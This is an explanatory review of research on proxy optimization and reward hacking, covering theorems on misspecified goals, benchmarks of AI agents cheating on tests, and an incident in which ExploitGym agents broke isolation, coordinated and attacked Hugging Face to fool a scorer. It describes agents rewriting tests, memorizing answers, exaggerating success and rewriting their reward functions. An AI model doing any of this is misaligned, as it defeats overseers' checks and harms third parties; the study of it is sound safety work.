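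Their example is a website's recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, so the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the model requires the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If the proxy is the sum of these two, and no quantity can fall below zero, it is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The true value is then only about 14.1. In their own run of the example, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, the true value rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly.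 They tried every pair of features as the proxy, and each pair eventually left the website worse off than at the start.

The proof that omitted features end up at their minimum is short. Suppose the robot has settled in a state $s$ where the proxy is as high as possible, but some omitted feature $k$ is still above its minimum. The robot could then lower $k$ slightly and raise a feature $j$ that the proxy includes:

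$$s' = s - \varepsilon\,e_k + \delta\,e_j .$$

Here $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of each feature, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small positive amounts. Lowering $k$ doesn't affect the proxy, but it reduces the cost, which leaves room to raise $j$. The new state is within the limits and has a higher proxy score, so $s$ can't have had the highest score. This argument applies to every state except those where every omitted feature is already at its minimum.

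The proof holds at any exchange rate, so the exchange raises the proxy even if $\delta$ is a thousandth of $\varepsilon$. A weak optimizer may never find such a bad exchange, or may stop before reaching it, while a thorough one makes every exchange available.

### A worked example

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), illustrates the model with two features, which he suggests thinking of as happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. The true value is $x+y$. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone. The limits are

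$$2^x+2^y\le 20,\qquad x\ge 0,\qquad y\ge 0 .$$

The best state has equal amounts of $x$ and $y$, about 3.32 each, for a total value of 6.64. A robot that maximizes $x$ reaches a state where $y$ is zero and $2^x$ is 19, so $x$ and the total value are both about 4.25.

Suppose the world starts at $(3,3)$, where its value is 6. The model doesn't fix the robot's route, but one possible route first uses up the spare resources and then trades $y$ for $x$ one unit at a time:

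| State $(x, y)$ | Gain in $x$ | Loss of $y$ | Value $x+y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | – | – | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 0.58 | 0 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 0.42 | 1 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 0.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 0.08 | 1 | 4.25 |

A robot that stopped at $(4,2)$ would have captured four fifths of the possible improvement in its proxy, $x$, and left the world exactly as good as it found it. Gaining the remaining fifth lowers $y$ by two units, and all of the net damage happens in that stretch. Stronger optimization can therefore do more harm even though the goal never changes, because each further unit of $x$ takes away more $y$ than the last and nothing in the proxy would make the robot refuse the trade.

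If the world starts at $(2,2)$ instead, its value is 4, and the robot still ends up at a value of 4.25. The same optimization of the same wrong goal now makes the world slightly better. It also misses an opportunity, since the robot could have passed through $(4,2)$, which has a value of 6, on the way.

Neth measures two kinds of loss separately. Ideal proxy loss is the best attainable value minus the final value. This gap is about 2.40 wherever the robot starts. Actual proxy loss is the starting value minus the final value, which is 1.75 from $(3,3)$ and −0.25 from $(2,2)$. Actual loss is the relevant measure for comparing a competent agent with an idle one, because an idle agent leaves the world at its starting value.

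### When does the robot leave the world worse than it found it?

Driving some features to their minimum isn't always bad. Neth gives an example where the limit is $x+y\le 5$, the true value is $x+2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Maximizing $y$ pushes $x$ to its minimum, but this also maximizes the true value, because a unit of $y$ is worth twice as much as a unit of $x$ and counts the same toward the limit.

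Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such cases with a condition called compactness. For every level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and satisfy the cost limit must be closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the cost limit or makes the world worse than the chosen level. They show that this holds, under some further technical conditions, when each feature is worth less and less relative to its cost as there is more of it.

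They prove that optimization can become arbitrarily harmful if and only if compactness holds. If it does, then for any proxy that leaves something out, the robot will eventually reduce the world's value to any given level, however terrible, provided that the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough. In Neth's example, lowering the minimum of $y$ from 0 to −1 would reduce the final value to about 3.29, so even a world that started at $(2,2)$ would end up with less value than it started with. A minimum of −10 would reduce the final value to about −5.7.

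One of Neth's two objections to compactness is that it is too weak to show that proxy optimization does any harm in a given case, because the result depends on how low the minimums are. His original example satisfies compactness, yet the world that starts at $(2,2)$ ends up better off, because $y$ can't go below zero.

He also thinks it is too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. If things can only get so bad, then there is a level of value that every affordable state meets. Those states stretch on without end (the definition ignores the features' minimums), so the set isn't bounded and compactness fails. Neth demonstrates this by replacing $x+y$ with

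$$\sigma(x+y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which ranks every state in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The robot behaves just as before and ends up in the same corner, which is still worse than $(3,3)$. Only the scale has changed, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two conditions to use instead:

- Minimal Balance: in every attainable state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
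- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every attainable state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Minimal Balance guarantees that the robot misses the best outcome, because the robot minimizes all the omitted features and the best outcome doesn't have them all at their minimum. The robot can still improve on the starting point, as it does from $(2,2)$. Actual Balance guarantees that the robot does worse than nothing. The best state with $y=0$ is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at $(3,3)$ but fails at $(2,2)$. Both conditions survive the change of scale, because they depend only on which states are better than others.

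Accepting Actual Balance means accepting that minimizing one of the omitted features would be worse than the present. Since the robot is known to minimize all of them, this is nearly the conclusion itself. Actual Balance is useful because it replaces an abstract requirement on the shape of a set with a claim people can argue about. Neth argues that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so losing an important feature entirely would outweigh any gains elsewhere. In his example, an academic department maximizes its number of publications. It might do well to accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for having none of any significance.

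Actual Balance fails in CoinRun because the agent starts with no coins to lose. It holds in Tree Gridworld if a lasting forest is worth more than one quick harvest.

The harm depends on how much influence a system has as well as how hard it optimizes. The theorem concerns the lowest value to which the robot can push a feature, and a recommendation system can't push a community's well-being to the lowest level imaginable. If a system has little influence, the lowest level it can reach may be close to the starting level, and then Actual Balance will probably fail. Giving the same system more influence allows it to push the feature lower.

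A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something that isn't part of the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a step towards that goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward, $M$, but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time, which lowers its average reward. An agent that stays at the intermediate step earns a higher average under the proxy, $M/20$. An agent that maximizes this proxy therefore stays there and never reaches the goal, although the proxy is only slightly wrong. The maze agent that hoarded keys made a similar mistake, but it lost little because it eventually ran out of keys to collect.

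### How much would a designer have to specify?

A designer might hope to avoid this harm by describing the intended goal in more detail. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much detail would be enough.

In their model, an outcome is everything the agent observes from start to finish. The true reward $r^*$ scores each outcome between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences, and the proxy $\hat r$ scores it differently. Both depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about. The agent knows how its environment works and follows whichever policy has the highest expected proxy reward. $\hat V$ is the true reward this policy earns on average.

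Whether $\hat V$ counts as catastrophic depends on two baselines. The first, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward that an uninformed policy can earn. Such a policy, like the untrained robot's, contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The second, $\overline V$, is the best expected true reward that comes from maximizing an uninformed reward function, and $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward. An uninformed reward function also contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An example is a random network that assigns scores to camera images. A superintelligent robot that maximized it would know exactly how the world works and use that knowledge for an arbitrary purpose.

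The argument is meant for situations where $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ are close to zero and $V_0$ is much higher. A superintelligent robot with a random goal, unlike an untrained robot, might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Performance counts as catastrophic when $\hat V$ is below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies somewhere between $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. Since $\hat V$ is an average, catastrophic performance could mean a moderate loss every time or a small chance of ruin.

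In their example of a coding agent at an electricity company, $V_0$ is the value of running the grid as people run it now, which the company keeps if the agent does nothing. They then suppose that a superintelligent agent maximizes a proxy based on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Both are sensible things to measure, but the proxy omits, for instance, the price of electricity and whether engineers can still change the software. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reasoning implies that the agent would sacrifice either of these for slightly fewer outages if it could.

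Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the least information that the proxy must contain for the agent to stay at or above the threshold:

$$\mathbb I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_{o}\,p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\middle\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right).$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\mathbb I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy contains. If the designer communicates her preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least this long.
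- $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the attainability of an outcome $o$. It is the chance that an agent doing its best to bring about $o$ would succeed, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.
- $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are. Here they are two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability $a=V^\dagger$ and one with probability $b=\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$. The divergence is $a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$, which is zero if the coins are the same and grows as $b$ approaches zero.

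The divergence roughly corresponds to the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. Specifying only one isn't enough, because the designer has to choose the proxy without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. She needs to include enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be reachable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, she needs about a million of them.

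Suppose that the threshold is 0.5, the baseline $b$ is 0.001 and the attainability is one in a million. Then the divergence is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.001}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.999}\approx 3.98,$$

and the proxy must contain about 4 million bits about the true reward. With any less, the agent's performance is catastrophic by definition.

Four million bits is only about half a megabyte. It is a lot to ask of someone who communicates by choosing between two options at a time, because each choice provides at most one bit, but it is tiny next to the data that developers use to train a language model (though most of those data aren't about anybody's preferences). How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on the numbers, and mostly on one of them:

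| Baseline $b$ | Attainability | Bits required (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | One in a million | 4 million |
| One in a billion | One in a million | 14 million |
| 0.001 | One in a billion | 4 billion |

The requirement increases a thousandfold when the attainability is a thousand times smaller, but only about three and a half times when the baseline is a million times smaller.

Marklund and colleagues expect much larger totals. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, since an outcome includes every prompt and log entry, and that the contingency plan might contain millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure is the less convincing of the two estimates, because the divergence depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and not directly on how long it takes to describe one. For the divergence to reach even one terabyte with a threshold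 of 0.5, the baseline would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. That is conceivable if almost every outcome in the count is noise, just as almost every random string of letters is gibberish, but it is a strong assumption about an electricity grid.

### Testing the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution. Knowing that one outcome is good then doesn't help predict whether any other is. Two possible years of well-run electricity supply would have unrelated true rewards even if they differed by only a single log entry, so the designer has to specify safe outcomes one by one.

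Theorem 2 partly relaxes this assumption. It groups outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and only the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula is the same, except that it uses the attainability of a cell instead of that of a single outcome. The requirement tends to be smaller because the agent can aim for any outcome in a good cell.

The authors argue that the requirement may not be much smaller. They consider an environment without randomness and assume that similar outcomes are equally attainable, so the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the example above still requires 4 million bits. But suppose instead that each cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one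 is attainable is then about 63%, and the requirement falls to about six bits. Neither assumption is realistic. Similar outcomes probably tend to be attainable together, but not always, and the theorem could be alarming or nearly empty depending on how strong that tendency is.

Another assumption is that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a version of their model where the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person can react. Only switching it off immediately is sure to avoid a loss. But if the robot never wastes resources and the proxy always includes the features that currently add the most value for the resources needed to increase them, small steps make the world better. In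 Neth's example, increasing $y$ takes fewer resources than increasing $x$ once the world reaches $(3.58, 3)$, so switching the proxy to $y$ then would bring the world back towards its best state.

Neth replies that this remedy requires the person to measure every feature and its effect on the true value, and that if she could do that, she wouldn't have needed a proxy. The result also requires that the robot not change the world too much between updates. A faster optimizer leaves her less time to notice that the proxy has stopped working, so this is another reason to expect stronger optimization to do more harm. Marklund and colleagues think an agent that kept learning the designer's preferences would need less information at the start, but they leave open whether this would be enough to avert catastrophe.

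A more basic assumption is that the optimizer maximizes fully. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot eventually gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score, and Marklund and colleagues' agent picks the best of all possible policies with full knowledge of its environment. Their main theorems describe the result of full maximization and don't imply that every increase in optimization strength makes things worse. In Neth's example, value rises before it falls, and limited optimization can do real good. The theorems support the claim that a strong enough optimizer of a wrong goal does harm, but they don't show when more strength starts to make things worse.

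Neth acknowledges that his results concern the long run, and that predicting how quickly a robot will approach the end state requires further assumptions about its route. Competing agents, accidents and ordinary lack of control could also prevent a system from ever driving a feature to its minimum, though he thinks it would be unwise to count on this.

Finally, the proof about omitted features assumes that lowering one always frees something the robot can use. This is true of a fixed budget, but in many real trade-offs the gains eventually run out. A grid operator can skimp on maintenance to pay for new lines, but only until the neglected equipment starts to fail and causes outages, so even an operator that cared only about minimizing outages would maintain its equipment.

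### From a misspecified reward to a learned goal

In these models, a system maximizes the proxy its designers gave it, but the CoinRun agent pursued a proxy, moving right, that was not in the reward its designers specified.

Much of the reasoning applies regardless of where the goal came from, because the mathematics concerns what a system maximizes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setup requires the proxy to depend on a subset of the features that people value, which would exclude "move right" if nobody cares about the agent's position. Neth points out that the proof doesn't need this requirement. Even if the true value depends on $x$ alone and the proxy on $y$ alone, a robot that maximizes $y$ will drive $x$ to its minimum as long as the two compete for resources. He adds that this may explain why the correlation between a proxy and its target tends to disappear under strong optimization.

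In CoinRun, moving right hardly competes with collecting coins, because it doesn't use them up. Under the model, a learned goal would do much more damage if pursuing it consumed something that people needed.

Marklund and colleagues' way of counting information also works for learned goals. A policy can't contain more information about the designers' preferences than its training provided, and even a lot of training may provide very little. In CoinRun, for instance, a million more levels with the coin at the right-hand end wouldn't have helped distinguish getting the coin from reaching that end.

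But Theorem 1 assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment, which fits a learned goal badly. The assumption makes sense when a designer specifies a goal before the agent has learned anything about the world. The CoinRun agent, however, learned its goal from its environment, where coins were always on the right. This dependence might make a learned goal safer than the theorem implies, if training steers the system toward outcomes that are both attainable and acceptable. It might also make the goal fail as soon as the environment changes, as it did when the researchers moved the coin.

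The other difficulty is that a trained policy may not maximize anything. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but they note that developers often stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen. Such a system isn't explicitly optimizing an objective based on outcomes when people use it, though it may behave as if it were. They leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work. The CoinRun agent, for example, just keeps jumping against the end wall, whereas an agent that maximized its distance to the right would use whatever else the game allowed to get further.

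## Do more capable AI systems do more harm when their goals are wrong?

Researchers can study trained systems directly by keeping a flawed objective fixed, making the agent more capable, and measuring how well it does what its designers wanted.

### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) constructed nine flawed proxies for the true reward across four simulations, trained agents on a proxy and scored the agents on the true reward. The agents controlled some of the cars on a highway, set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, such as the average speed of traffic instead of the average commute time, and one monitored only part of the road.

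They varied capability mainly by increasing the number of parameters in the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. As checks, they also trained some agents for longer, let some act more precisely, and gave some agents better information.

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those, it fell suddenly because networks beyond a certain size switched to a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the agent controlled a car trying to merge onto a highway. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway moved faster and greatly outnumbered those on the ramp. But the people in the stopped car were stuck, and the average commute got longer. This change in strategy was hard to predict from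 the smaller networks' results.

It is debatable whether the more capable agents did harm in two of the five cases. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward because that included political cost, and strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a poorer patient. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so the larger network's treatment must have used over 4,200 extra units for each visit it avoided, though some patients would still prefer that treatment.

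The other four proxies did no such damage as networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints, so the score rose too. Another of the four, also in Riverraid, put too little weight on smooth flying. Training an agent on it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it, so the number of harmful proxies depends partly on whether capability increases through network size or training time.

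The researchers chose the proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. The experiments show that the damage can grow with capability, but doesn't have to. A flawed proxy can also look good beforehand, since in most cases the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward.

### Cheating on tests

Leading language models are harder to study this way because outsiders can't make one more capable while keeping everything else the same, so researchers compare different models instead. They mostly look at specification gaming, which this literature calls reward hacking. The usual example is a programming agent that passes its tests without solving the problem.

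In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. An honest model always fails such a task, so any pass means the model cheated. The tasks came from SWE-bench, which involves repairing real software with many files, and LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained puzzles. Tasks have a "one-off" version, in which one test expects a wrong answer, and a "conflicting" version, in which two tests contradict each other.

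On the SWE-bench tasks, more capable models generally cheated more often. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the one-off versions. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was older and less capable.

These rates depend heavily on the circumstances, even for a single model:

| Tasks given to GPT-5 | Instructions | Cheating rate |
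|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict, with the option to stop and ask for a human | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict | 1% |

Instructions don't always help much. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents reward hacked in 57.1% of their runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

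METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR trusted none of these figures. It also doubted that the model's abilities were significantly beyond those of other leading systems, so capability alone probably doesn't explain why the model cheated more. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its system card, the document it published about the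 model's safety and testing.

Other comparisons found no increase, or found a decrease. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) let agents read and edit the tests for 154 hard programming problems. Their results, which they have since extended to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, show no significant trend in cheating by release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the cheating rate fell over time and as capability increased.

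In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), more capable models showed less reward hacking. Each of the benchmark's 30 tasks has visible tests, which check features one at a time, and hidden tests, which check them in combination. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. All the models passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models passed fewer of the hidden ones and so had larger gaps.

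Some of that gap comes from blatant cheating. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But the gap may also include agents that write features that don't work together because they are poor programmers. ImpossibleBench has the opposite bias, because it counts only successful cheats and misses failed attempts. Skill therefore tends to raise a model's measured cheating rate in ImpossibleBench and lower it in SpecBench, regardless of how inclined the model is to cheat.

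Zhao and colleagues also gave the same agents more rounds to improve their code, which is closer to strengthening optimization while keeping the goal fixed. The gap between performance on visible and hidden tests persisted, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

### What changes along with capability

Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as skill. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study by the software company Cursor which found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for GPT models. In ImpossibleBench, the Claude models were the exception. If only capability mattered, the exceptions should not depend so much on the developer and the test.

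Training can greatly change how often models in the same family cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model that had received more reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, DeepSeek-V3 cheated at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at 13.9%. The survey does not infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because their training, prompts and tasks differ.

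A few experiments vary model size more directly. In one environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a cheating rate of only 8% by the end of training, and the paper reports that cheating became substantial only above a certain size. This resembles the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found.

Task difficulty makes the falling rates harder to interpret. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as puzzles such as Wordle became harder. A better model finds a fixed set of problems easier, so it may cheat less on them but just as much on problems it finds hard. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule this out. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models cheated more on altered versions of the easier tasks, perhaps because an agent must understand complicated software before it can cheat on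 its tests.

Whether a problem can be solved honestly also matters. In a study by Gabor and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote test answers directly into its code on one of 145 ordinary problems, but on four of nine problems whose tests were flawed or rejected valid answers.

Access to more tools also tends to increase cheating. The models Zhong and colleagues tested cheated more on SWE-bench tasks when they had a fuller set of tools, and developers tend to give newer models more tools. A drop in detected cheating could also mean that models have become better at hiding it, which METR says would be a concern.

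### How often and how badly

A cheating rate measures how often systems cheat, and most of the cheating in these benchmarks harmed nobody. Marklund and colleagues likewise describe most reward hacking in the earlier literature as benign, but their electricity example shows how the same behaviour could be dangerous. The coding agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds at which equipment shuts down, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Rewriting a test in a benchmark produces a wrong score, but doing so for a real grid could remove the last warning before a blackout.

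The more serious behaviour seems to be rarer, at least in the few cases where it has been measured. Rogero cites an analysis in which the research organization Transluce searched real programming sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both, but classed just under 2% of the sessions as severe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models on tasks that became progressively easier to game. In fewer than 1% of trials on new tasks, the models rewrote their own reward functions. Further training didn't eliminate the behaviour, but according to the review, it is uncertain whether models would do this under natural conditions.

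Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but clearer evidence that they cheat in more sophisticated ways. The second finding may matter more for the argument that wrong goals become more dangerous as models become more capable. A system that cheats half as often can still do more harm if it has learned to reach targets outside the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

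In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the attack and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must attack a target program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30 to 40% of the targets can't be attacked that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

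The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce the answers that ExploitGym asked for, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had used the wrong method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack grew out of attempts to fool this scorer, and that stealing answer keys was a less important motive. Activity declined after many of the runs had ended and the attack had revealed little that would help fool the scorer.

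The agents understood the task. Their instructions clearly limited them to the specified weakness, and their written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Their apparent goal, a passing score, was trivial, and attacking Hugging Face was only a means to it.

Less capable agents might not have managed this, but the investigation didn't include a comparison that could test that. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that Wijk and colleagues call highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats as having "High" capability in cybersecurity.

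Numbers mattered as well as individual skill. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long time to work. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making a certain discovery. The chance that at least one of them would make it is

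$$1-(1-0.001)^{1200}\approx 0.70.$$

If the agents are a tenth as likely to make the discovery, the chance falls to about 0.11. If an attack needs three such discoveries, the more skilled group succeeds about 34% of the time and the less skilled group about 0.14%. A large group can compensate for a lack of skill, but skill matters more with each additional step. Sharing also helps the weaker members, who can use discoveries they couldn't have made.

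Circumstances also helped the agents. Some had budgets large enough to run for days, they had access to shared infrastructure, and OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity safeguards for the test. Weaker agents might have done some of the damage with the same opportunities, and capable agents might have done none without them. The investigation did not cover how far the intrusion compromised Hugging Face, so it is better evidence of what the agents could reach than of how much harm they did.

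### Flawed rewards and misgeneralized goals

When a language model cheats, it is often unclear whether it is doing what a flawed reward reinforced, like Pan and colleagues' agents, or has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, like the CoinRun agent.

ImpossibleBench only evaluates models, so any tendency to put passing tests ahead of following instructions must come from earlier training. If the tests used in training were sound, passing them always coincided with doing the task, much as reaching the end of a level did with getting the coin. Cheating on ImpossibleBench would then be goal misgeneralization. If the training tests had loopholes and the model earned reward by exploiting them, it learned to cheat during training.

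Some evidence supports the second explanation in OpenAI's case. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for more than two months during training, and that OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed in early July. He argues that continuing to train the models reinforced this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose, though one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why so many joined in.

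If training rewards cheating, a later model may cheat more because it has had more practice, not because it is more capable. A better test would make an agent more capable while it pursued a wrong goal learned from a correct reward. Tree Gridworld, in which a forest disappears, comes close to this on a very small scale.

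## Is a wrong goal dangerous when it is pursued weakly?

The theorems about proxies describe systems that maximize a wrong goal completely, and most real systems fall far short of that. The Tree Gridworld agent left its forest standing while it was still unskilled, and Neth's robot improved the world before making it worse. If this pattern is common, developers could get useful work from a system with a flawed goal by limiting how hard it pursues that goal.

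### Why the first steps usually help

Neth expects the members of his publication-maximizing department to do better research at first, and to start sending journals variations of the same paper only when time runs short.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction earn more reward.

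Suppose the proxy and the true reward point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, and training starts from a policy inside the shape. Moving straight in the proxy's direction then increases the true reward too. When training reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward.

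Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated worlds. Each proxy blended the true reward with an unrelated one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell from its peak as optimization got stronger. They generated the rewards at random, so 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often real proxies behave this way.

### Choosing the best of *n* answers

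Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues had a large "gold" reward model label pairs of answers in place of people, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. The labels were always correct by the gold model's standard, so the proxies' errors came from how they learned, as the CoinRun agent's did.

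The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is to have the language model write $n$ answers and pick the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger $n$ means stronger optimization. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the system from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this method is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. They called its square root $d$ and found that the true reward, meaning the gold model's score relative to the original model's average, follows the curve

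$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the reward peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$ and returns to zero when $d=10$, beyond which the original model would have been better.

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
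| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| About $7\times10^{43}$ | 10 | 0 |

These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are only illustrative, and the last two rows go far beyond the experiment, which stopped at 60,000 answers. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 would make the peak come earlier, at about 1,400 answers, and halve its height. In the experiment, smaller proxy models had larger values of $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and only then ran the test with 60,000 answers, so the formula correctly predicted results it had not been fitted to.

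Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may go on favouring length after it has stopped helping. Strong optimization can create this distribution shift itself, by selecting answers that the original model would hardly ever have written. Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal spread, half of any gain in the proxy would be real, and the true reward would keep rising.

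Increasing the size of the language model didn't have the same effect as increasing $n$. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, but the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Two sizes don't establish a trend, but a more capable model is evidently not always a stronger optimizer of its proxy.

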